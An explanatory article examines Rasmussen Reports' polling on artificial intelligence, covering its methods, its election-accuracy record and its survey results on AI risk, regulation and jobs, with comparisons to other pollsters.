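# Rasmussen Reports polls on artificial intelligence: what US voters were asked and what the answers show

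## How Rasmussen Reports polls and how its record is judged

Rasmussen Reports is an American polling and media company that publishes surveys on politics, business and daily life. Scott Rasmussen founded it in 2003. Since 2023 the company has asked national samples, mostly of people it classifies as likely voters, whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, whether the government should regulate it, and what it will do to jobs. In 2025 it also published two AI surveys with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Conservatives often quote the company's polls, but many analysts distrust them. The credibility of the AI results depends partly on how the company collects its data and partly on its long-disputed record in election polling.

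### The company and its founder

The private equity firm Noson Lawen Partners owns Rasmussen Reports, according to the company's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*. Noson Lawen's president, Ted Carroll, runs the company, and Mark Mitchell directs the polling. A basic subscription costs $4.95 a month and gives access to the articles. A "Platinum" membership at $19.95 adds the crosstabs, which break down the answers by group, such as age, race or party. The company states in a standing note under its releases, such as *Democrats +6 on Final Generic Congressional Ballot* (2026), that "we pay for the polls ourselves" and that it earns its money from subscriptions, sponsorships and advertising. However, some surveys have an outside sponsor or partner.

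Pulse Opinion Research does the calling and questioning for Rasmussen Reports. The company's *What Our Wikipedia Page Should Tell You* describes Pulse as its commercial polling operation and a source of revenue, so Pulse is not an independent check on the company.

Scott Rasmussen left Rasmussen Reports in July 2013 and, by the company's account, has had nothing to do with it since. His current firm, RMG Research, does the fieldwork for surveys published under the name Napolitan News. Some of those surveys also ask about AI, so the two sets of results are easy to confuse. Ballotpedia's *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for March 26, 2024* (2024) notes that neither he nor RMG is affiliated with Rasmussen Reports. The methodology note under a poll usually shows which organization it came from. Napolitan News Service (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted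 entirely online by RMG. A typical Rasmussen Reports survey covers likely voters, by telephone and online, and lists Pulse in its note.

### From the telephone call to the percentage

Rasmussen Reports' *Methodology* explains that the telephone part of a survey uses a single digitally recorded voice instead of an interviewer. A computer program sets the order of the questions and dials randomly selected numbers, keeping the regions in proportion. Weekday calls usually go out between 5 and 9 p.m. The company argues that this method lets every respondent hear the same words in the same tone, and that nobody has to tell a stranger an unpopular opinion. For the second argument it cites its own survey of August 2016, in which 17% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were less willing than in earlier campaigns to tell others how they would vote. This is some evidence that voters are reluctant to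 share their views, but it doesn't show that a recorded voice makes them less reluctant.

The calls go to landlines. People without one can be included only through the second part of the sample, which comes from internet panels, standing pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys. The company describes its panel as "demographically diverse" and picks participants from it at random, but this does not make them a random sample of the country. If the panel's members volunteered, this is an opt-in online sample, and its quality depends on how volunteers differ from everyone else. The company's methodology page and FAQ do not state how panel members are recruited or exactly what share of respondents come from the panel. This missing information matters most for young adults, few of whom have landlines, so it also affects the survey of voters under 40 discussed later.

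Rasmussen Reports then screens for likely voters by asking about past voting, interest in the current campaign and intention to vote. Likely voters are a narrower group than registered voters or all adults. Other pollsters use similar questions, but the Quinnipiac University Poll switches to likely voters as an election approaches, whereas Rasmussen Reports polls them on political subjects all year round. In a year without a national election, its questions about AI therefore go to people it expects to vote in a contest that may be a long way off. This leaves out adults who don't vote, though AI may affect their jobs just as much.

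The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches targets for the population. Suppose people under 40 make up 20% of a sample but 30% of the electorate. Each of them then counts as 1.5 respondents, and each older person as 0.875. Rasmussen Reports weights by age, race, gender, political party and "other factors" that it does not list.

Weighting by party is contentious because the pollster has to choose the targets. Census figures supply targets for age and race, but the census does not record party, and people can change their party from one month to the next. Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog on survey methods, published the targets that Scott Rasmussen had used before the 2004 election, 35% Republican and 39% Democratic, and described routine party weighting as a departure from normal practice. Rasmussen Reports now sets its targets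 with what it calls a dynamic system, which draws on voting history, national trends and recent polls. In a November 2021 thread that the conservative site Twitchy reposted, the company said it reviews the targets after major elections, and it quoted 2020 exit polls that showed 37% Democrats, 36% Republicans and 27% unaffiliated.

Weighting polls by party was unusual in 2004 but has become common. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or by past vote. This makes a poll more stable when one party's supporters are reluctant to respond, but it introduces an error when the weighting target is wrong. The size of this error can be estimated from the company's final poll of 2026, in which 88% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans backed their own party's candidates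 for Congress. Shifting one percentage point of that sample from Republicans to Democrats would increase the Democratic lead by between 1.5 and 1.7 points.

### The margin of sampling error

Every release carries a margin of sampling error, the range within which chance alone would usually keep the result. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a certain answer, the margin at the customary 95% level of confidence is

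1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. With *p* at 0.5, the expression simplifies to 0.98 / √*n*, and pollsters normally quote this one figure for the whole survey. The margin is about 3 points for 1,067 respondents and almost 9 points for a subgroup of 128, a plausible size for one row of a crosstab. The difference between two such subgroups has an even wider margin, about 12 points.

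The margins of error that Rasmussen Reports publishes do not always match the formula. The company reported 4.5 points for a poll of 500 Massachusetts voters (Rasmussen Reports, 2012), close to the calculated 4.4, but 2 points for the 1,442 likely voters in its final 2026 poll, where the formula gives 2.6.

The calculated margin of error is a minimum. Unequal weights reduce a sample's precision, so with the weights in the age example above, 1,067 interviews are only about as precise as 1,004 equally weighted ones, and real surveys weight on several traits at once. The formula also assumes random selection, which opt-in panels don't use, and it doesn't account for question wording or for who hangs up.

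### The election record

The dispute over the company's accuracy dates back to the 2010 midterms, when Scott Rasmussen still ran it. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the polling site FiveThirtyEight, examined 105 of the company's late polls in races for senator and governor. They missed the final margin by 5.8 points on average and leaned almost 4 points towards Republicans, according to *Rasmussen* by Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group. On election night, Silver had counted 70 to 75% of about 100 polls as overestimating the Republican, as quoted in The New Republic's *Rasmussen Fails*, while a pollster without a lean would expect about half. The Hawaii poll was off by 40 points, the largest error in a database going back to 1998, as The Daily Beast (2010) reported.

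Rasmussen Reports defended its 2010 record. Its *Election 2010* concedes that it missed the Nevada Senate race, where its last survey had the Republican Sharron Angle 4 points ahead and the Democrat Harry Reid won by 5, but adds that the two had been within three points of each other in eight of its nine surveys since July. Its *Final Rasmussen Poll Results* quotes the political scientist Larry Sabato, who thought that it "caught the major trends of the election year". Sabato could be right about the direction of the polls and Silver about their distance from the results. The company now also points to 2014, when it called 33 of 36 Senate races correctly, but a poll can name the right winner and still be far off on the margin, as its Hawaii poll was.

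Silver calls this kind of lean a house effect, meaning that a pollster consistently favours one party compared with other pollsters or with results. In 2013, the New Republic's *Rasmussen Reports Loses Scott Rasmussen, But the Inaccurate Polls Will Remain* blamed the lean on Rasmussen's refusal to interview people on cell phones and on weights that assumed too many white Republican voters. The internet panels were meant to reach people whom landlines miss, but the lean persisted in the final national polls.

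| Election | Final Rasmussen Reports poll | Result | Error towards Republicans, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, president | Romney +1 | Obama +4 | about 5 |
| 2016, president | Clinton +1.7 | Clinton +2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2018, House | Republicans +1 | Democrats +9 | nearly 10 |
| 2020, president | Biden +1 | Biden +4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2022, House | Republicans +5 | Republicans +3 | about 2 |
| 2024, president | Trump +3 | Trump +1.5 | 1.5 |
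| 2026, House | Democrats +6 | Democrats +13.5 | 7.5 |

All seven errors are in the same direction, but their size varies a great deal. In 2016 the company came very close, and its boast that it "nailed the exact margin" is fair if the margins are rounded to whole points. In 2020 it missed by 3.5 points, which compared well with its rivals, most of which overestimated Biden, and FiveThirtyEight ranked it third for accuracy that year. In 2024 it was close again, and *2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), judged that year a good one for public polls generally.

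Rasmussen's 2018 miss was the largest of any major firm that polled the national House vote. The company replied at the time that Democrats had done poorly for an opposition party in a midterm, and it still says in its FAQ that its question "correctly identified" a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. That claim is hard to accept, because the question is about House votes and a one-point Republican lead does not suggest a Democratic House.

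Rasmussen Reports' last poll before the November 2026 midterms had Democrats ahead by 49% to 43%. A week after the vote, with more than 116 million ballots counted, the Cook Political Report's tally had them ahead by 13.5 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). Chance is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point miss, because the margin of sampling error on a six-point lead among 1,442 people is about 4.9 points. Most other pollsters also underestimated the Democrats. Rothschild gives the final polling average as 8.9 points, so about 4.6 points of the miss were common to the industry and the other 2.9 were the company's own. RMG Research, the founder's new firm, placed in the top five of a ranking by the pollster AtlasIntel, which put itself first.

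Weighting by party and past vote may have contributed to the general miss, as Rothschild suggests. If a pollster models the electorate on the last presidential election and the president's supporters then stay home, the sample will include too many of them. The two worst misses in the table both came in midterms under a Republican president, which fits this explanation, but two elections are weak evidence.

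The company rejects the charge of a Republican lean and says its weighting targets contain more Democrats than Republicans. That may be true, but the targets can still contain too few Democrats.

### 538 and the complaints about conduct

In mid-2023 the argument over Rasmussen Reports shifted from its accuracy to its transparency and media ties. G. Elliott Morris, who had succeeded Silver at FiveThirtyEight (later 538), then part of ABC News, wrote to Carroll threatening to exclude the company from the site's averages and forecasts. Morris asked where the company got its telephone numbers, what the "other factors" in its weighting were, and whether it weighted before or after screening for likely voters. He also asked whether Fox News or Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, where the company's head pollster was a regular guest, ever suggested questions in return for coverage.

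Silver objected, although he disliked the company and thought its questions about the 2020 and 2022 elections were leading. In *Polling averages shouldn't be political litmus tests* (Silver, 2023), he called Rasmussen's accuracy "average, not poor". He wrote that its house effect was real, but that a statistician can estimate a steady lean and subtract it. He thought most of the technical questions were nitpicks that few pollsters could answer in such detail, and that the questions about right-leaning media were a political test.

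The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed with Silver on several points in Gelman (2023), *What data to include in an analysis?*. He pointed out that FiveThirtyEight's rules under Silver had already required pollsters to answer basic questions about their methods and funding. Subtracting a pollster's lean works only if the lean is steady, and Gelman argued that there is no reason to expect a steady lean if someone is manipulating the surveys. He also argued that giving a poll almost no weight amounts to leaving it out. In his view, using bad statistics to promote false claims about elections discredits a pollster, but appearing on Fox News does not. The main disagreement between the two men is whether Rasmussen's errors come from its standard methods or from choices it makes poll by poll, and the election record cannot fully settle that. Seven errors in the same direction suggest that the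 standard methods are the cause, but the errors range from 0.4 points to nearly 10, which makes them difficult to correct for.

The polling site 538 dropped the company in March 2024, and a spokesperson said it had failed to meet the site's standards for pollsters. By then the site rated pollsters on openness about their methods as well as accuracy, as Morris explains in *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*. The company had published the 2023 letter, and in its FAQ it answers critics generally by saying that its record provokes "jealousy and partisan attacks", and adds, "We're not the outliers, they are." FlowingData's *New York Times fills poll tracking gap left by FiveThirtyEight shutdown* (2025) records that ABC News shut 538 in March 2025, which in practice ended the exclusion. Decision Desk HQ, an election-data firm, was still carrying the company's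 surveys in July 2026, including *Democrats Lead Shrinks in Midterm Forecast* (2026).

In September 2024, the activist group American Muckrakers published emails that it said showed Rasmussen Reports sharing results with Donald Trump's advisers before the public saw them. The New Republic's *Major Conservative Poll Cited by Media Secretly Worked With Trump Team* reported that one email concerned the Heartland Institute, later the partner in the two AI surveys. The group's claim that tax and election laws were broken is an accusation, not a finding. Sharing results early would not by itself change them, but it would fit poorly with the company's description of itself as independent and nonpartisan, with a "bi-partisan staff" and no donations to candidates. That description is general and does not address the emails.

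A Rasmussen Reports poll in Arizona gives readers more reason for concern. Four months after the Republican Kari Lake lost the 2022 election for governor, the company polled 1,001 people there and concluded that she had won by 8 points. Mitchell presented the gap between the poll and the count as a sign of cheating, though a pollster would ordinarily conclude that something was wrong with the poll.

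### Why elections are only an indirect test of issue questions

Rasmussen Reports' polls on AI cannot be checked against election results. *A Lesson in Reading Polls* (2023), a commentary on the site Electoral-Vote.com, says that pollster ratings are based on election results because those are measurable, and that the company takes its greatest liberties in opinion polls, where the results are "not testable". The claim that the company does this deliberately is a guess about motive, but even if it is wrong, the ratings do not measure how accurate the AI polls are.

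Election results show whether a pollster's sample has roughly the right mix of partisans and whether its likely-voter screen picks out the people who vote. They are a weak test of question wording, because the ballot fixes the choice and most voters know the parties. AI questions have no official wording, and many respondents may first hear of the subject in the recorded question. Gelman gives an example from abortion polling. In 2023 the company reported that likely voters approved of the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, by 52% to 44%. A CBS/YouGov poll had 44% approving and 56% disapproving, and in a Gallup poll 61% called the decision a bad thing. The company's question mentioned that each state could now make its own abortion laws and, unlike Gallup's, did not mention constitutional protection. Gelman thought the wording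 might explain part of the gap, and the restriction to likely voters another part.

A partisan lean may distort answers to AI questions less than it distorts election polls. If the whole 7.5-point miss of 2026 came from having too many Republicans in the sample, shifting 4 to 5 percentage points of the sample from Republicans to Democrats would correct it. On an AI question where the parties' answers differ by 10 points, the same correction would change the topline (the percentage for the whole sample) by about half a point. This calculation assumes that the Republicans and Democrats who respond think about AI as other members of their parties do. Election results can't confirm that, especially for people who answer surveys online.

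## The company's own questions on danger, regulation and jobs

Rasmussen Reports asked about AI as early as July 2018, when it put one question to 1,000 adults: "How likely is it that artificial intelligence will eventually take over most human jobs?" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2018). Its more recent AI surveys conducted without a partner focus mainly on jobs and regulation, and the company reserves much of their detail, including the breakdowns by party, for subscribers.

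### A figure on danger from another pollster

An April 2019 poll in which 57% of voters called AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race circulates under the Rasmussen name, but it is not a Rasmussen Reports poll. The company's founder, Scott Rasmussen, ran it through his own venture, ScottRasmussen.com, almost six years after he left the company. He and HarrisX, an online polling firm, surveyed 1,004 registered voters on April 17 and 18. A blog's copy of the release, *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), states that neither he nor his site has any relationship with Rasmussen Reports.

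The mix-up is easy to make. Hot Air's *A majority now recognize the threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a conservative news site, names Scott Rasmussen in its text but labels the quoted figures "Rasmussen". The same post reports that only 16% of voters saw a very serious threat, so the 57% figure is milder than it sounds. The figure is also old. In 2019 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see AI as a threat, but in some other polls in 2026 Democrats have been the more worried party.

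Readers could make the same mistake with two later results from Scott Rasmussen. Ballotpedia's *Scott Rasmussen's Number of the Day for March 1, 2023* (2023) reports his finding that 14% of registered voters had used ChatGPT. Napolitan News Service (2025) reported his July 2025 poll, in which 41% said AI poses a serious threat to national security, 23% said it does not and 36% were not sure.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is 16 points higher than Scott Rasmussen's 2019 result, but the two aren't directly comparable. He asked voters how serious a threat AI is, while Quinnipiac asked adults whether a possible future threat concerned them, and people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. When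 asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

In its spring 2025 survey with the Heartland Institute, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters directly how concerned they were about AI. The answers appear in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025).

### Regulation or the free market

In March 2026, 61% of likely voters told Rasmussen Reports that the government needs to regulate AI technology, while 25% thought it should "stay out of the way and let the free market decide" and 13% were not sure, according to *Regulate Artificial Intelligence, Most Voters Say*. The company asked again in mid-September, polling 1,074 likely voters. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that 64% then supported regulation, 26% preferred to let the free market decide, and 10% were not sure.

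That rise is too small to distinguish from chance. Both polls have a sampling error, and the two errors can pull in opposite directions, so the margin on a change is wider than the margin on either poll. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

If the March sample had about 1,000 people, the margin is 4.2 points. Even with no change in opinion, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Rounding adds some doubt, because the unrounded difference between the two samples could be anything from 2 to 4 points. The company would need roughly 2,000 respondents in each poll to establish a 3-point change.

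Weighting makes the margin of error even wider. Quinnipiac includes the effect of weighting in its published margins. For its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, it reported a margin of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 under the simple formula. Rasmussen Reports' margin of 3 points for 1,074 voters comes from the simple formula, which ignores weighting. If weighting reduced its precision as much as Quinnipiac's, the margin on the change would exceed 5 points.

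The other answers suggest little changed. Support for regulation rose by 3 points while the "not sure" share fell by 3, and support for the free market barely moved. Among people who picked a side, 71% chose regulation in both March and September.

The majority is solid, but the answers show little about what these voters want. A person who answers "regulate" may be thinking of fake campaign videos or of safety tests for the most powerful models, and may want Congress or their own state to act. People who would rely on existing law, or who want the industry to police itself under public pressure, also have no obvious answer to choose.

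Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports on a Fox News survey from May in which 51% of registered voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the federal government, 39% to state governments and 54% to the tech industry. Respondents could choose more than one. They split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

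Some voters who dislike regulation in general may still accept a particular rule. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults how the federal government should treat AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Of those surveyed, 38% favored a ban, 45% favored compulsory disclosure, and only 11% wanted no regulation. In Rasmussen Reports' survey the same month, more than twice that 11% share chose the free market. Differences between the two samples probably don't explain the whole gap.

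### How other pollsters' results on regulation compare

No other pollster asked Rasmussen Reports' question, so any comparison has to account for the wording. Other polls include those by Quinnipiac and Fox News, and a survey by Scott Rasmussen's current firm that asked voters to weigh two risks against each other (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

| Poll | Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
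|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, September 2026 | 1,074 likely voters, telephone and online | Whether government needs to regulate AI or leave it to the free market | 64% regulate, 26% free market |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 adults, live telephone interviews | Whether government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, mostly live telephone interviews | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
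| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters, online | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

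Rasmussen Reports' 64% is near the middle of these results, and the wording can explain much of the spread. Napolitan's question links strict regulation to a specific harm, Chinese leadership in AI, but links no harm to the alternative, and it drew the least support for the regulatory side. Quinnipiac's March question doesn't mention the free market, so a person who likes markets but wants one or two more rules can say the government isn't doing enough.

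Safety standards drew 86% support even though the question mentioned slower development as a drawback. Many respondents don't consider it one. In the same survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

A Republican lean in Rasmussen Reports' sample cannot explain much of the 10-point gap between its 64% and Quinnipiac's 74%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough, a difference of 29 points. Even shifting 4 to 5 percentage points of the sample from Republicans to Democrats, enough to correct the company's miss in the November 2026 House vote, would raise support for regulation by less than 1.5 points.

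The parties do not always divide this way. On Napolitan's question, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats called limited regulation the bigger risk (Napolitan News Service, 2026). When Fox News asked whether rules should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats chose protecting the public.

The effect of the sample's age is harder to assess, because too many older respondents could push the company's result either way. Rasmussen Reports' calls reach only landlines, so its telephone respondents are probably older than the electorate before weighting. Fox News found that 84% of voters aged 65 and over considered AI regulation urgent, against 69% of those under 30, which would make an older sample more favourable to regulation. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, said the government was not doing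 enough, compared with 55% of people born before 1946.

The polls do agree on the general direction. Fox News, which reached most of its respondents on cellphones, and Quinnipiac, which calls both cellphones and landlines, each found large majorities worried about too little regulation. In October 2026, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* relayed a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters want new government rules for AI. Rasmussen Reports' majority is, if anything, smaller than those of Fox News and Quinnipiac, and the explicit free-market option is a likely reason.

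### Which party the issue favours

Rasmussen Reports also announced in September 2026 that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI. The pollster has a history of leaning Republican, so this finding is harder to attribute to its usual lean. Non-subscribers cannot tell how large the advantage was without the percentages.

Other polls that month gave conflicting results. On September 15, the day before Rasmussen Reports began its interviews, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena survey in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

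A better explanation is that many voters have no settled view of the parties on AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 29% saw no difference between them on AI or gave no opinion, the highest share for any of the seven issues. On the economy it was 10%. People without a settled view may answer according to how they feel about the parties generally, and Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House. Rasmussen Reports found Democrats ahead on other issues too, and published *Democrats Maintain Advantage on Taxes* one day after the AI release. The AI result may therefore reflect a good month for Democrats more than anything the party had said about AI.

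### Jobs in general and one's own job

The March 2026 release on regulation attributes the view that AI endangers people's chances of finding work to "a majority of voters who favor government regulation". This could mean that most voters see a threat to jobs, or only that most supporters of regulation do. In the second case, that majority could be as small as 31% of all likely voters.

The company's jobs series is clearer and goes back further. It samples all adults, including the non-voters left out of the regulation question. In 2022, 61% thought it likely that "robots or computers" would do most jobs in America 25 years later. The figure rose to 67% in 2023, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Could a Robot Do Your Job?*. In December 2025 the company asked 1,324 adults about "artificial intelligence" instead, and 64% thought it likely, according to *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence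 Could Do Their Job* (2025).

The rise between 2022 and 2023 was probably real. The company described the scenario in the same terms both times, and if each sample had about 1,000 people, the 6-point difference exceeds the 4.2-point margin of error for a change between two polls. The later fall from 67% to 64% is within that margin, and the change of wording would make even a larger difference hard to interpret. Many people wouldn't call a warehouse robot or a self-checkout till AI, though each is a robot or a computer. If the new wording made respondents think of fewer machines, it could have lowered the figure even while their expectations rose. It could equally have raised the figure if "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "computers" did. The company could have measured the effect of the wording by giving half the sample the old version and half the new.

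A smaller problem is that the 25-year deadline moves with each survey, from 2047 in the 2022 survey to 2050 in the 2025 one. Someone who expects machines to start doing most jobs in 2049 would have answered no in 2022 and yes in 2025 without changing their mind.

Respondents were much less likely to think that a machine could do their own work. In 2023, 21% said a robot could do their job, up from 14% a year earlier, while 61% said it could not and 18% were not sure, according to Sharyl Attkisson, a journalist who reposted the results. At least 28% of adults that year must therefore have thought both that machines would probably do most jobs and that a robot could not do theirs. In December 2025, 23% thought AI could do their job.

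These views are compatible. The general question is about 25 years from now, when many of the respondents will have retired, and the question about their own job, as the company reports it, has no date. Rasmussen Reports concluded in 2025 that Americans "don't see it as a threat to their own employment", which goes further than the question, because AI could threaten a person's job without being able to do all of it. Software that handles half the tasks in an office could not replace any one employee completely, but it might let the employer manage with fewer of them.

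Napolitan and Quinnipiac asked about the threat more directly. The Napolitan News Service (2025) survey was from December, the same month as the Rasmussen Reports poll, and Quinnipiac's followed in March.

| Poll | Jobs in general | The respondent's own job |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, December 2025, 1,324 adults | 64% think it likely that AI will do most jobs in 25 years | 23% think AI could do it |
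| Napolitan News Service, December 2025, 1,000 registered voters | 77% are concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs | 44% of people in the work force think AI is likely to affect it negatively in the next few years |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, 1,397 adults | 70% expect AI to reduce the number of job opportunities | 30% of employed people are concerned that AI may make it obsolete |

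Rasmussen Reports' 23% is lower than Napolitan's 44% and Quinnipiac's 30%, but those two percentages leave out people who don't work. As shares of everyone in the sample, they are 26% and about 19%. If Rasmussen Reports asked every adult, as the 2023 figures suggest, its result falls between them.

All three pollsters found more pessimism about jobs in general than about people's own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already reported this gap in April. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out themselves. She may be right, but the gap could exist without anyone deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated one job in five, the 70% who expect fewer opportunities would be right, and so would most of the workers who expect to keep their jobs.

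The other pollsters kept their wording constant, so their figures can show changes over time that the company's series cannot. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults in Quinnipiac's polls who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people worried about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Napolitan's surveys cover almost the same period as Rasmussen Reports' last two jobs polls. From June 2023 to December 2025, they recorded a rise in concern about AI taking jobs from 68% to 77%. Yet the share who thought AI would not create more jobs than it eliminates barely changed, from 47% to 49%, while the share who thought the opposite rose from 20% to 27%. Rasmussen Reports asked for a forecast, not a level of concern, so its nearly flat result does not contradict the growing worry that the other two pollsters found.

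## The May 2025 survey with the Heartland Institute

The Heartland Institute, Rasmussen Reports' partner in both of its 2025 AI surveys, is a conservative and libertarian think tank in Illinois, founded in 1984. It disputes the scientific consensus on climate change, and in the 1990s it worked with the tobacco company Philip Morris to cast doubt on the health risks of smoking. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Under 40 Voters Favor Socialism* notes that the institute has also had a project called StoppingSocialism.com since 2018.

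Heartland supports some rules for AI. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, argues in Blaze Media's *If AI isn’t built for freedom, it will be programmed for control* that the danger comes from the people who train the systems. His examples are Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of black Founding Fathers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek, which would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. He wants the law to make developers build AI around constitutional rights. His later Blaze Media column, *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models*, defends a Republican bill in Utah that would make leading developers disclose serious risks, although the White House reportedly opposed it. Heartland's writers reject a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as a response to job losses.

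### The sample

Rasmussen Reports and Heartland surveyed 1,067 likely voters by telephone and online from April 30 to May 4, 2025, with a stated margin of sampling error of 3 points. The company published the results in two parts, one on AI and one on socialism. The second release, Rasmussen Reports' *71% of Voters Reject Socialism* (2025), identifies Justin Haskins, a senior fellow at Heartland, as "the poll's primary author". Rasmussen Reports says it generally pays for its own polls, but even if it paid for this one, Haskins worked with an organization that campaigns on the issues the poll asked about.

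In the sample, 45% said they had voted for Harris in 2024 and 46% for Trump. Among respondents who reported voting for a candidate, Trump led by about 1.6 points, close to his actual margin of 1.5 points. This suggests that the sample had about the right balance of Harris and Trump voters, but weighting by party would help produce such a match even if the people within each group were unusual.

The table shows the main result of each AI question, with the party figures from the crosstabs published with Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

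| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 72% | 74% | 70% | 72% |
| Support a law making AI protect constitutional rights | 77% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be used more to control people than to empower them | 42% | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| Support AI access to personal data to help cure diseases | 51% | 47% | 58% | 48% |
| Support a basic income if AI eliminates millions of jobs | 62% | 65% | 55% | 63% |

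### Concern about AI

The first AI question described AI as "a significantly more important part of the U.S. economy and society" and asked how concerned respondents were. 31% were very concerned, 41% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned. The introduction was fairly neutral, but respondents could choose only between degrees of concern. In June, Pew Research Center (2025) included excitement among the choices. Half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. The two polls are compatible, because someone who is excited about AI can also be somewhat concerned.

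Rasmussen Reports and Heartland didn't ask what people were concerned about, and Heartland's writers have offered different explanations. Kendal's first Blaze Media column connects the concern to political bias in AI. In The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming*, he and Jack McPherrin, a Heartland research fellow, call the anxiety "clearly tied to economic disruption", while admitting that the question did not mention job losses. Either explanation may be right for some voters, but the 72% figure isn't evidence for one over the other.

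A wrong mix of parties could hardly have produced the result. The sample was about 35% Democrats, 33% Republicans and 32% others, so the total is the average of the three party figures, weighted by those shares:

0.35 × 74 + 0.33 × 70 + 0.32 × 72 = 72.0.

Moving 5 points of the sample from Democrats to Republicans gives

0.30 × 74 + 0.38 × 70 + 0.32 × 72 = 71.8.

This 5-point shift lowers the total by only 0.2 points. The opposite shift is the more likely correction, judging by the company's election record, and would raise the total by the same amount. Even in a sample made up entirely of Republicans like those surveyed, 70% would have been concerned. The same 5-point shift would change each of the other four results by less than 0.6 points.

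This calculation cannot detect a problem with the respondents inside each party, and some of their other answers are hard to believe. In the crosstabs for Rasmussen Reports' *71% of Voters Reject Socialism*, 21% of conservatives have a favourable impression of communism, compared with 19% of liberals. Among voters who strongly approve of Trump, 39% say they are very likely to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. Some states let Republicans vote in a Democratic primary, but it is unlikely that so many of Trump's strongest supporters plan to. Many may have thought the question was about voting in 2028 generally, or picked an answer without much thought.

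Careless answers could have inflated the reported levels of concern and support. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that people who fill in a survey themselves tend to choose options near the top of a list. If the AI answers appeared in their published order, with "very concerned" or "strongly support" first, careless online respondents would have raised both figures. Telephone respondents tend to favour the last options they hear, which would partly offset this.

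Concern about AI varied much more by age than by party. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 63% were concerned, compared with 82% of those aged 65 and over. This 19-point gap is about twice its margin of sampling error, even though the younger group had only 139 people. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, also found that older adults were more likely to see AI as a danger. The sample's mix of ages therefore affects the overall result more than its mix of parties does. Moving 5 points of the sample from the oldest group to the youngest would lower the overall 72% by about 1 point.

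But the age gap is mostly in mild concern. In the youngest group, 33% were very concerned and 30% somewhat concerned, compared with 36% and 46% in the oldest. Older voters were also no more likely than the youngest to expect AI to control people. Part of the age gap may come from how people took the survey, since older respondents were probably more likely to answer by landline and younger ones online.

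### A law to protect constitutional rights

The pollsters first told respondents that the growing role of AI "raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people." They then asked about a state or federal law that would require companies to design AI to protect "the human rights contained in the Constitution", giving freedom of speech and of religious expression as examples. Among respondents, 77% supported such a law (48% strongly) and 11% opposed it.

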